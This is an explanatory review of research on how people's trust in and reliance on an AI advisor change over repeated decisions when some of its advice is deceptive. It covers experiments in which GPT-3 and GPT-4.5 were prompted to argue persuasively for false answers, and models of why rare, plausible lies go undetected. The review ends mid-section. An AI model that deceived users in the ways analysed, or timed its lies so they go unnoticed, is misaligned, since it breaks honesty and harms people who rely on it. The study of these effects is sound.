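# Trust in an AI advisor that sometimes deceives: how reliance changes over repeated decisions

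## Trust, reliance and deception over a series of decisions

An AI advisor is a computer system that recommends an answer to a person, who then decides whether to take it. Examples include a chatbot that someone asks about a rash and a program that marks headlines true or false for a reader. Many AI advisors are now large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce fluent text. They can give a reason for any recommendation, right or wrong. People also tend to return to the same advisor, so it matters how their reliance on it changes over many decisions when some of its advice is false but comes with a plausible explanation.

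One view is that experience protects people. A decision-maker who sees the advisor make a mistake gives less weight to its next recommendation and, if the errors continue, stops listening. Research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm that outperforms the alternative, especially after seeing it err, supports this view. The opposing view is that reliance stays high when the deception is rare and hard to detect, because people seldom learn that the advisor misled them. An advisor that is right nineteen times in twenty builds a good track record, which makes people more likely to trust its one false answer.

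The disagreement affects how to interpret much of the existing research. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out that most experiments on AI persuasion test people the first time they use a system. Those experiments overstate the danger if people are good at learning how far to trust the system, and understate it if people come to trust it more as they use it.

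Relying heavily on an advisor that sometimes lies can be reasonable. Suppose someone working alone would get 70 of 100 questions right, while the advisor gets 95 right and lies on the other five. If they always follow the advisor, they also get 95 right, and to do better they have to spot the lies. Calibration is how closely people's reliance on an advisor matches its accuracy. The detection rate is the share of the advisor's false advice that people recognise as false. A person who always follows this advisor is close to calibrated but has a detection rate of zero.

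### One trial of the standard experiment

Psychologists call the usual set-up the judge-advisor system, where the judge is the person who decides. In one trial from *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), a participant reads the statement "The black box in a plane is black" and rates it on a slider from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Suppose she picks 2. The screen then shows the AI's verdict that the statement is true because the box is coated with a corrosion-proof aluminium paint commonly known as matte black. The statement is actually false, as the boxes are bright orange, which makes them easier to see after a crash. She can now revise her rating, with the slider starting at her original 2. Suppose she moves it to 4. In this experiment, the trial ends there. In other experiments, the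 screen then shows the correct answer, which is called ground-truth feedback, and she learns that the advice was wrong.

Without the first judgement, nobody could tell whether a person who gave the advisor's answer in the end had followed the advice or would have given that answer anyway. Asking for it also makes the experiment a little unlike everyday life, where people often ask a chatbot before they have formed any view.

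The advice varies more, from a bare label to a label with a sentence or two of explanation to a whole conversation. Jones and colleagues had participants answer 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discuss five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for up to five minutes each. They ran the experiment once with ground-truth feedback and once without, and the feedback made a large difference.

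An advisor can only build a track record if the same one returns over repeated trials. The series in these experiments are short. Jones and colleagues used five conversations and Danry and colleagues used twenty statements, with each series completed in one sitting. Someone who uses a chatbot at work might exceed both numbers in a morning.

### How trust differs from reliance

Trust is the decision-maker's belief or feeling that the advisor is dependable. Reliance is whether the decision-maker adopts the advice, moves toward it or ignores it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure the two, also distinguishes trust as a subjective perception from reliance as an observable behaviour.

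The distinction between trust and reliance matters because the link between them is weak. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that correlated people's trust in automation with their use of it, and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. For example, a person may distrust a chatbot but use its answer anyway because she is short of time, or trust it but ignore its answer because she already knows the answer herself.

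Trust and reliance can be strongly linked within one person over time even if their correlation across people is low, and the within-person link is what matters over a series of decisions. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) first hypothesizes such a link, between the trust a user reports at the end of one problem and their likelihood of accepting the AI's answer on the next. It also notes that earlier work found that a person's general propensity to trust did not predict reliance.

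Researchers usually measure trust with rating scales, and a common one is the twelve-item Trust in Automation Scale. In 2025, McGrath and colleagues validated it for current AI systems and cut it to three items, short enough to repeat during an experiment. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such instruments, reports that scores on both versions changed when experimenters changed how trustworthy the system was, and that the short version predicted people's intention to rely on the system. The review also cautions that a high or low score alone cannot establish good judgement, which depends on whether trust changes with the evidence about the system's performance.

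The simplest measure of reliance is the switch rate, which is the share of trials on which the person ends up with the advisor's answer, out of those where their first judgement disagrees with the advice. It excludes trials where the two already agree, because accepting the advice there looks the same as ignoring it.

The switch rate needs a baseline, since an unsure person may switch for no particular reason. Jones and colleagues set the chance of a spontaneous switch at (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the person's confidence in the first answer on a scale from 0 to 1. This chance ranges from zero for someone who is certain to one half for someone with no idea. The baseline averaged 40% on the last question of each series, which they picked for low confidence. A switch rate of 60% would be modestly above the baseline on that question, but far above it on a question people felt sure about.

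When the answers are numbers, researchers can use a finer measure, the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

Suppose a person first estimates 40, the advisor recommends 60, and the person settles on 50. The weight is (50 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 0.5, meaning she moved halfway to the advice. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice, exceeds 1 if she moves past it, and is undefined if the advice equals her first estimate.

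The average weight people give to advice can hide whether they detect deception. If half the advice is false, an ideal decision-maker gives weight 1 to the true half and 0 to the false half, for an average of 0.5. A person who moves halfway toward every piece of advice also averages 0.5, but has not detected any deception. Readers can distinguish these two cases only if researchers report the weights for true and false advice separately.

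### Errors, lies and misleading explanations

False advice is an error if the advisor has the answer wrong, and a lie if the advisor has, or could produce, the right answer but argues for another. The difference in people is intention, but it is less clear in AI systems, where experimenters define it by the instructions they give. Jones and colleagues, for instance, prompted their model to argue for an assigned answer and authorised it to produce false information, although it could answer the questions correctly if asked. The word "lie" here describes that set-up and does not depend on a theory of what happens inside the model.

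Decision-makers have trouble telling the two apart. After five conversations, each followed by the correct answer, participants in the same study judged how likely it was that the advisor's false statements were accidental mistakes, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to mislead. Where the advisor had argued for the wrong answer in all of the first four conversations, the average ratings on a 7-point scale were 5.7 for mistakes and 5.9 for deliberate misleading. Those participants knew well enough that the advisor was often wrong. They could not say why. (The two questions do not exclude each other, so some people may simply have believed both.)

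A deceptive explanation is a justification that makes a false answer look true, and it need not use invented facts. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), the later, published version of the experiment, opens with an imagined case. A reader sees a headline claiming that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis and asks an AI assistant about it. The assistant confirms the headline and blames greenhouse gases from lyophilisation (freeze-drying) and chromatography (a method of separating substances). Vaccine makers use both processes, but there is no evidence that either contributes significant emissions. A reader who looks the processes up will find that they are real and may become more convinced.

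The experiment's materials also include deceptive explanations whose facts are false. One supports the claim that Meryl Streep has won no Academy Awards by stating that she has won none and has a single nomination. The claim would follow if this were true, but she has won three. Catching this explanation takes knowledge of the subject, whereas catching the vaccine one takes noticing that the conclusion does not follow from the facts. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee the verdict it supports, and logically invalid otherwise.

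### Danry and colleagues' experiment

In the 2024 version, Danry and colleagues had 1,192 people in the United States each judge 20 statements by the procedure described above. They gave 589 participants news headlines and the rest trivia. About half of each group saw only the AI's verdict ("This is true" or "This is false"), and the others also saw an explanation. About half of the AI's feedback was deceptive, meaning that it called a true statement false or a false one true.

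The researchers generated the explanations with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. They had it complete "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because..." for each statement, regardless of whether the statement was true. For each headline, they generated five honest and five deceptive explanations, ranked them with software and checked the best ones by hand. The final set had 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation.

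Deceptive explanations moved people's ratings further than honest ones did. On the 5-point scale, honest explanations shifted ratings by 0.54 points for true headlines and 0.39 for false ones. Deceptive explanations shifted them by a further 0.40 and 0.29 points, for totals of roughly 0.94 and 0.68. These figures come from 6,000 ratings by the 300 people who saw headlines with explanations, a quarter of the full sample.

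This comparison needs caution for two reasons. The researchers did not preregister it, meaning it was not in the analysis plan they filed publicly beforehand. It also measures how far ratings moved without adjusting for how far they could move. If someone already rates a true headline 4, an honest explanation can raise the rating by at most one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by up to three. When people's initial ratings lean the right way, the scale itself therefore gives deceptive explanations some of their advantage. The result is weaker evidence that deceptive explanations were more convincing, sentence for sentence, than that they moved people's ratings further.

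The comparison with bare verdicts is sturdier, because chance decided who saw explanations. Adding up the coefficients in the paper's regression gives the average belief in each case, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true):

| What the AI showed | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict only | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct verdict, honest explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
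| Wrong verdict only | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong verdict, deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

A wrong verdict on its own caused most of the loss in people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, leaving them barely able to do so. When a deceptive explanation was added, they believed the false headlines slightly more than the true ones.

For trivia, a wrong verdict from the AI also changed people's beliefs substantially, but adding an explanation had no significant further effect. Danry and colleagues suggest that people have little at stake in trivia and will take the AI's word without a reason. The explanation's logic mattered only for false headlines, where a logically invalid explanation raised belief less than a valid one. Scores on a short test of reflective thinking did not significantly affect how much deceptive feedback swayed people on headlines. People who considered themselves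 knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were, if anything, more susceptible to the deceptive explanation.

The experiment has large gaps as evidence about repeated advice. Participants were not told the right answers between items, and they learned only in the debriefing that some of the feedback had been deceptive. They had no sure way of seeing the advisor err, so the experiment did not test the hope that people rely less on an advisor after seeing it err. The advisor also misled half the time, which makes it very different from one that lies rarely. On true-or-false statements, advice that misleads half the time is no better than a coin toss, so the best response is not to rely on it at all. GPT-3 is also several generations old, and newer models can presumably write better deceptive explanations.

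The study measured trust only once, in a six-question survey after the last statement. People who reported more trust had also followed the wrong verdicts further, but the survey cannot show which came first. People may have called the AI trustworthy because they had already gone along with it for twenty items.

The version published in 2025 does not fill these gaps. It covers only the half of the experiment that used headlines, reports the same coefficients, and does not analyze results by trial order, although every participant saw the statements in a random order. In it, Danry and colleagues call for longer-term research on repeated exposure. They have posted their data, so if the files record the order of the statements, anyone could check whether the twentieth deceptive explanation worked as well as the first.

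A more recent experiment, *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), did measure trust item by item. In it, 205 people saw 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 each time. Thirty of the 40 answers were wrong, yet average trust fell only from about 4.9 at the start to 4.5 near the end. Whether the previous answer was right or wrong made almost no difference to how much people trusted a wrong answer. Average trust in wrong answers was 4.38 after another wrong answer and 4.40 after a right one.

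Fan and colleagues also report that trust fell to nearly 2 after ten "detected" deceptions in a row. But they count any rating of 3 or below as a detection, so the participants with ten in a row are largely people who tend to give low ratings, and the drop is weak evidence about learning. Participants also never answered the questions themselves, before or after the advice, so the experiment measured trust over 40 items but not reliance. Because Patton and Wickens found only a low correlation between trust and reliance, a drop of 0.4 points in trust is a poor guide to how many of the thirty wrong answers participants would have adopted.

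## The view that people abandon an advisor after seeing it err

Experience can protect people from a deceptive advisor if they find out that an answer was wrong and rely less on the next one. They do not have to know whether the advisor misled them deliberately or made a mistake, which Jones and colleagues' participants had trouble telling apart. The best evidence that people rely less on an advisor after seeing it err comes from research on statistical forecasts, most of it older than today's chatbots.

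### Five studies of choosing between a model and a human

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, named the tendency and tested one possible cause, seeing the algorithm make mistakes. Their example is a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. Most people would shrug this off if they had chosen the new route themselves, but many would hesitate to use a GPS again if it had made the choice.

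In Study 1, participants played an MBA admissions officer and used application data, such as test scores and interview quality, to forecast real students' performance as a percentile of their class. They learned that analysts had built a statistical model from the same kind of data. Three groups then went through 15 practice applicants and saw the true result after each one. One group saw its own forecasts, another saw the model's, and the third saw both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten new applicants, with one choice covering all ten.

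The other studies varied this design:

| Study | Participants | What they forecast | The choice | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | MBA students' success | Model or oneself | $1 for each of ten forecasts within 5 percentiles |
| 2 | 206 | MBA students' success | Model or oneself | One of three schemes, up to $10 |
| 3a | 410 | US states' rank by departing air passengers | Model or oneself | $1 for one perfect forecast, less $0.15 per rank of error |
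| 3b | 1,036 | As in 3a | Model or oneself | As in 3a |
| 4 | 354 | MBA students' success | Model or a participant from Study 1 | As in Study 1 |

The model beat the humans in every study. The humans' average error was 15–29% larger than the model's for the MBA students and 90–97% larger for the air passengers. Yet in all four studies that varied what people had seen, those who had watched the model forecast were less likely to bet on it. (In Study 2, everyone saw both forecasters.) A reanalysis of the original data, *Reproducing the original findings*, gives the counts for Study 3b, the largest:

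| Forecasts seen in practice | Chose the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 145 of 267 | 54% |
| Their own | 157 of 261 | 60% |
| The model's | 111 of 253 | 44% |
| Both | 106 of 255 | 42% |

Overall, 57% of the people who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 43% of those who had. The drop looks larger in some of the other studies. Kluver, in a short review also called *Algorithm Aversion*, reads the original chart as showing that about 60–70% of people chose the model when they had not seen it perform and 20–40% when they had.

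People who saw both forecasters were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them, across the five studies, had watched it outperform the human during practice. When Dietvorst and colleagues looked only at those who had seen the model win, the drop in choosing the model remained significant in three of the four studies, but not in Study 3a.

These results show that seeing errors reduces reliance, but a fall from 57% to 43% does not mean that people generally abandon the model. In Study 3b, about as many people rejected the model without having seen it err as chose it after seeing its errors. Each participant made only one choice, after 10 or 15 rounds of practice, so the studies cannot show how many errors it takes for someone to stop using the model, or whether that person would later return to it.

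### Whether people judge algorithms more harshly than humans

Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after the same mistake. Their main evidence is confidence ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. In Study 1, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts fell less, from 2.70 to 2.47, when they saw their own errors, and that drop could be due to chance. The same pattern appeared in Studies 3a and 3b, even though the model's mistakes were smaller than the humans'.

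In these three studies, however, the human forecaster was the participant, and people may forgive themselves more easily than they forgive any advisor, human or machine. Study 4 avoids this problem by using another person's forecasts. Seeing the model's forecasts lowered average confidence in the model by 0.44 points, and seeing the other person's forecasts lowered confidence in that person by 0.32. Both drops were significant, and they were much closer in size than those in Study 1.

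People's more specific expectations also fell by about half for both forecasters in Study 3b. Participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly and expected to rank about 17 perfectly themselves. The true figures were 6 and 2. Those who had seen the model's forecasts expected it to rank 15 perfectly, and those who had seen their own expected to rank 8 perfectly. The evidence that people lose confidence in an algorithm when they see it err is therefore solid, but the evidence that they would be more lenient with another person is weaker. Experiments that give human and AI advisors equal track records, covered in a later section, test that comparison more directly. The argument that experience protects people doesn't depend on the comparison, because it requires only that reliance on the AI falls.

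Researchers disagree about why people react this way. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) mentions a desire for perfect predictions and a low tolerance for an algorithm's mistakes. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, later work by Dietvorst and Bharti suggests that people may accept worse average performance for a chance at a near-perfect forecast. The 2015 ratings do not fit this explanation well, because participants in every condition thought the model was more likely than the human to produce a perfect forecast. Among participants in Study 3b who thought the model was more likely than they were to produce one, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

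Participants also rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This may help explain their reaction to the model's errors, since they would expect it to repeat a mistake that a human might not. People might be more forgiving of a chatbot that accepts a correction and promptly gives a better answer, but these studies did not test that.

### Evidence that trust is easier to lose than to gain

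Research on trust in institutions supports the same view. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) proposed the asymmetry principle, that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In the survey behind it, archived as *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*, people rated whether each of 45 hypothetical news events about the management of a nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust, and by how much. Bad news affected trust much more than good news did.

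Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. They also examined how much of the pattern comes from prior beliefs, since people who already dislike such food may give bad news more weight because it fits their view. In two earlier surveys, *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) found that people's initial trust in the nuclear industry or the food supply mattered, as did whether the news was good or bad. A decision-maker who begins with high trust in an AI may therefore react less to its first error than the asymmetry principle alone would suggest.

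These surveys are indirect evidence about advice. Respondents rated each event in isolation, so the surveys did not track how trust changes over a series of events. Respondents reported how their trust would change, rather than how they would act on a recommendation. The comparison also depends on the events chosen, because a serious accident is bigger news than a routine inspection that goes well.

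Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, came closer to studying repeated advice-taking. They measured how much weight people gave to advice and how advisors' reputations formed. People discounted advice in favour of their own opinion, which Yaniv and Kleinberger call egocentric discounting. They also judged advisors quickly, and advisors lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

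Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. Suppose a person thinks an advisor is equally likely to be good, meaning right 95% of the time, or poor, meaning right 60% of the time. A correct answer is about 1.6 times (0.95/0.60) as likely to come from a good advisor, while a wrong answer is 8 times (0.40/0.05) as likely to come from a poor one. For an unbiased person, one wrong answer therefore cancels the effect of four or five correct ones. But if only one answer in twenty is wrong, the person still becomes more confident over time that the advisor is good. An asymmetry of this size protects people much less from an advisor that is rarely wrong than from one that is often wrong.

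### Before the first error, people often favour the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people relied more on advice labelled as coming from an algorithm than on identical advice labelled as coming from other people. These participants did not start with a general distrust of algorithms, which would have given them some protection. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw a recommendation of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. The average weight of advice was 0.45 if the label said the estimate came from an algorithm and 0.30 if it said other people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move up by 9 pounds for the algorithm and by 6 for the people.

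The effect also appeared in forecasts of where songs would rank on a chart (0.37 against 0.21) and of how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues described the attraction experiment to 119 academic researchers, who predicted, on average, that people would favour the human advice.

One experiment reused the air-passenger task from Study 3a, without a practice round. When participants chose whose forecast should determine their pay, 88% picked the algorithm's over another participant's, and 66% picked it over their own. Algorithm appreciation, the tendency to give more weight to advice because it comes from an algorithm, was weaker when the alternative was people's own judgement. It was weaker still among 70 national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from any source. As a result, their forecasts were less accurate than those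 of ordinary participants who received the same algorithmic advice.

The two sets of findings are consistent because they concern different moments. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the 2015 studies who had not seen any forecasts also preferred the model or were indifferent, and seeing the model perform lowered its appeal. Other researchers have often cited the 2015 studies as proof of a general distrust, which those studies did not find. People therefore tend to start out fairly willing to follow an advisor that deceives, and any protection has to come from what they see afterwards.

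### The size of the error and the power to adjust the answer

People do not always abandon an AI advisor after seeing it err. In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, a series of experiments with statistical forecasts, participants learned how large the AI's or the human's previous error had been. Aversion disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's became larger. Participants did not abandon the AI if the feedback suggested that the two had the same error. They were put off when the AI's error was larger than the error they expected from a human, but not when the AI merely did worse than they had expected it to.

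On this account, people sensibly compare the advisor with the alternative. This weakens their protection against deception in the most important case, because someone who reasons this way should keep following an advisor that is much more accurate than they are, even after catching it in a lie.

The comparison cannot be the whole explanation. In Study 3b, participants who had watched both forecasters estimated that the model's forecasts were off by 6.5 ranks on average and their own by 8.3. They correctly ranked the model as more accurate, but 58% still bet on themselves. The pay scheme makes this slightly less odd, because forecasts that were off by seven or more ranks all earned nothing, so pay did not depend exactly on average error. But the model would also have earned them more on average.

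People are also much more likely to use an imperfect model when they have some control over its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 288 people forecast how 20 high school students had scored on a maths test. They knew that the statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they could not change its forecasts, 32% chose to use the model, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule it on 10 of the 20 students.

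Those who could adjust each forecast used less than half of the adjustment allowed, changing the model's figure by 4.7 percentiles on average. In a later experiment in the series, the size of the limit hardly mattered, and even a very small permitted adjustment made people more willing to use the model. In another, participants received feedback and then decided whether to keep using the model. Being able to adjust its forecasts kept them from losing confidence in it after it erred.

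Someone who asks a chatbot for advice can nearly always edit the answer, use part of it or ask again. The 2015 studies offered an all-or-nothing choice, and people are least willing to use an imperfect algorithm under that condition. These studies therefore probably overstate how many people would stop using a chatbot after a visible mistake. Being able to adjust an answer gives little protection against a convincing lie, because a person can only correct what looks wrong.

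### How well aversion holds for current AI

Researchers have only begun to repeat this work with current AI, and a system that writes paragraphs is very different from a model that outputs a percentile. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. The 577 participants first watched it attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. Before each result, they predicted whether the tool would succeed, and afterwards they saw a summary that included the error rate. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. They bid from a fixed sum of money, so bidding too much could cost them money.

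More errors led to lower bids, as the aversion view predicts, but the decline was modest. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Between one error and five, the tool's success rate fell by 44%, from 90% to 50%, but bids fell by only 22%. People who bid in proportion to the success rate would have cut their bids about twice as much. This experiment shows no sign of the overreaction found in the 2015 studies. However, it did not include a group that saw the tool make no errors or offer a human alternative, so it does not test algorithm aversion in its original form.

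Anthis and colleagues had also expected errors on easy diagrams to reduce trust more than errors on hard ones, because failing at an easy task makes the tool look unpredictable. The average bids were $0.23 and $0.25, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If this carries over to advice, people may not treat a false answer to a simple question as a stronger warning than a false answer to a hard one.

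Studies of other kinds of AI show both too little reliance and too much. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, concludes that people do not generally distrust algorithms or defer to them. Among the experiments he reviews, Filiz and colleagues found that experience with feedback reduced aversion to algorithms in forecasting, as participants learned how the algorithm compared with them. This goes against the simple prediction that people use an imperfect algorithm less as they see more of it. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf also found that feedback on performance increased reliance on AI, although many people still wanted to keep personal control.

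Other results in the survey suggest that people don't always abandon a bad advisor. Chevrier and colleagues found that participants were more likely to follow poor advice from an algorithm than from a human, and earned less as a result. Germann and Merkle studied people who delegated investment decisions and found no general aversion to algorithms. Investors cared much more about returns than about whether a human or an algorithm produced them, but they had trouble telling skill from luck, which slowed their move to better algorithms. The same difficulty could keep someone with an advisor that had only been lucky.

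Some aversion to conversational AI has nothing to do with errors. Irlenbusch describes a field experiment on a truck-sharing platform in which a voice chatbot told drivers at the start of the call that it was an AI. Their response rate fell by 11%, before the chatbot could make a mistake. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) also cites recent work on why customers dislike service chatbots. Avoiding a system because it is an AI reduces exposure to its lies and its good advice equally, and it does not protect people who have already decided to use the system.

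Jones and colleagues' experiment, which found a large effect of ground-truth feedback, is still the closest to a direct test. Together with the diagram study, it suggests that people who see more errors from current AI systems still use them less. There is much less evidence that people judge these systems unusually harshly, or that one bad answer is enough to make people stop using them.

### What the protection requires and what it costs

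In all of the 2015 practice rounds, the true result appeared next to the forecast. Anthis and colleagues' participants could see whether each diagram matched the intended one, and then read the error rate in a summary. The reaction these experiments measured depends on such feedback, because people cannot penalise an error they do not know about. Based on their results, Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they do not see. They presented this as hopeful because their algorithms were honest and better than the alternative, but it is the reason for concern when an advisor deceives.

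People who abandon a model after seeing it err earn less on average. Participants in Study 3b would have earned an average of $0.49 by betting on the model and $0.30 by betting on themselves. In Study 1, the figures were $1.78 and $1.38. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore treat this aversion as a costly mistake, and much of the later research is about how to reduce it.

Abandoning an advisor can reduce a person's correct answers just as much when the advisor's errors are lies. In the earlier example, a person alone gets 70 of 100 questions right and the advisor gets 95. Suppose the advisor first lies on question 20, and the person finds out and never consults it again. She has 19 correct answers so far. On the remaining 80 questions, she avoids four more lies but can expect to make 24 mistakes of her own. Her expected total is 75 correct answers, 20 fewer than if she had kept following the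 advisor.

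## The view that rare, plausible deception keeps reliance high

People may rely less on an advisor after catching it in a lie, but catching one can take a long time when the advisor is mostly accurate. Many users will not encounter a lie early on, and those who do may find the advisor's explanation convincing. Meanwhile, each answer that looks right gives them another reason to stop checking.

### How long lies can go unnoticed

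Suppose an advisor lies on one decision in twenty, at random. The chance that ten decisions in a row contain no lie is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Most people who have consulted this advisor ten times have therefore received only honest advice and have had no warning from experience that it lies.

The others may not recognise the lies they meet. If their detection rate is one in five, they notice a lie on one decision in a hundred (1/20 × 1/5). The chance of noticing none in 50 decisions is 0.99⁵⁰, which is again about 60%, although the average person has received two or three lies by then. In general, if *p* is the share of decisions with a lie and *d* is the detection rate, the share of people who have noticed nothing after *n* decisions is

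$$(1 - pd)^n$$

For an advisor that lies on one decision in twenty, this gives:

| Detection rate | After 10 decisions | After 50 | After 100 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every lie | 60% | 8% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| One in two | 78% | 28% | 8% | 1% |
| One in five | 90% | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| One in twenty | 98% | 88% | 78% | 61% |

People who detect one in five lies miss four, on average, before they notice their first. This average is the same whether the advisor lies on 5% of decisions or 1%, but at 1% the four missed lies are spread over a longer time. An advisor that lies on 5% of decisions is right 95% of the time, but to these users it seems right 99% of the time.

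Low detection can keep reliance high even when lies are common. If an advisor lies half the time, as in Danry and colleagues' experiment, and people notice one lie in five, the advisor seems right 90% of the time. Someone who gets 70% right alone would conclude that the advisor is better than she is, even though it does no better than guessing on true-or-false questions.

The formula assumes that everyone has the same detection rate. If one person in five spots every lie and the other four spot none, the average rate is still one in five, but about 82% of people notice nothing in 50 decisions. The formula also assumes that true advice never looks false and that lies occur at random, though an advisor that chooses when to lie may not lie at random.

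The last column of the table is a problem for this view. If people detect one lie in five, 87% of them will have noticed at least one after 200 decisions, which is 20 days of use for someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day. So over longer periods, reliance stays high only if people hardly ever detect lies or if noticing one has little effect on their reliance.

Noticing a lie may well change little. At that detection rate, half of users have noticed their first lie by the 69th decision. A user who first notices one at that decision has already seen 68 answers that looked right. In the earlier example of a good and a poor advisor, one wrong answer cancelled the effect of four or five correct ones, so this user still has strong grounds for thinking the advisor is good.

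### People assume honesty until something triggers doubt

The detection rate of one in five was an assumption, but research on lying gives reasons to expect a low rate. Levine's *When to believe lies* reports that, across hundreds of studies, people sorting true statements from false ones were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They also believed statements more often than they doubted them, even after a warning that some might be lies, so they recognised truths more often than lies.

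Participants in those studies were asked to look for lies, unlike people in everyday conversation. Truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Levine, holds that people accept what others tell them without considering whether it is true, until something triggers doubt. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021), he argues that without a trigger, people detect almost no lies as they hear them. His favourite example is that participants in experiments almost never suspect a research confederate, an assistant who poses as another participant.

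A wrong answer with no explanation could trigger doubt about the advisor if it clashes with what the reader already believes. A deceptive explanation may resolve the clash before she starts to doubt. If so, the explanation only needs to be good enough that she never thinks to check, which is a lower standard than surviving a check.

Constant suspicion is a poor defence when lies are rare. Levine reports that suspicion makes people better at recognising lies and worse at recognising truths, and that the gains and losses average out in experiments. But the balance depends on how common lies are. Suppose wariness makes a person catch ten more of every hundred lies and reject ten more of every hundred truths. If half the advice is false, the gains and losses cancel out. If one answer in twenty is false, over 100 decisions she catches an average of 0.5 more lies and rejects 9.5 more true answers.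 Wariness is then worthwhile only if falling for a lie is more than 19 times as harmful as rejecting a true answer, which could be the case for medical advice but is unlikely for trivia.

Levine therefore treats the truth default as useful where most people are honest and being fooled does little harm. He also thinks people detect lies much better than the 54% figure suggests when they can check facts, draw on what they know and consider the speaker's motives. A chatbot user can check facts, but she may have little idea what motive its instructions give it. Low detection is thus not a fixed human limit, and whether she catches a lie depends largely on whether anything prompts her to check.

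The theory grew out of research on people deceiving other people. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) extends it to AI, beginning with students who used references that an AI had made up. Their behavior fits the theory, since anyone who doubted the references could easily have looked them up. But this is an anecdote, and it doesn't show how often users check.

### People miss what rarely appears

Even people who are looking for lies may miss them, because searchers tend to overlook things that seldom appear. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and study it with visual search tasks, such as finding a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that when targets appear on 10% of trials or fewer, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of them. The effect is much larger for extremely rare targets. In data from Airport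 Scanner, a luggage-screening app, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared on more than 1% of trials but only 27% of the "ultra-rare" ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

One explanation is that searchers adapt to what they usually find. When targets are rare, they become less willing to report one and give up the search sooner, as Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. Another is boredom. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a T among L shapes on 1,420 screens. The T appeared on 10% of screens for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the screens, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. They missed the T more often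 when it was rare, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect.

If deceptive advice works the same way, the detection rate will fall as lies become rarer. An experiment in which half the advice is false would then overstate the share of lies people catch when one answer in twenty is false. The table above would also be too optimistic if its detection rates came from such an experiment.

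The comparison with visual search is loose, however, because a reader can give a deceptive explanation her full attention and still believe it, while someone who looks straight at a T will recognize it. Some of the misses in these experiments are also easy to prevent. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that letting them correct their last response reduced the misses. Someone who has just read a chatbot's answer can also go back to it, but she needs a reason to do so.

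Other remedies have done less well. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including making people search in pairs and making them respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each response, helped people find rare targets, but these also produced more false alarms.

### Monitoring slackens when people have other work to do

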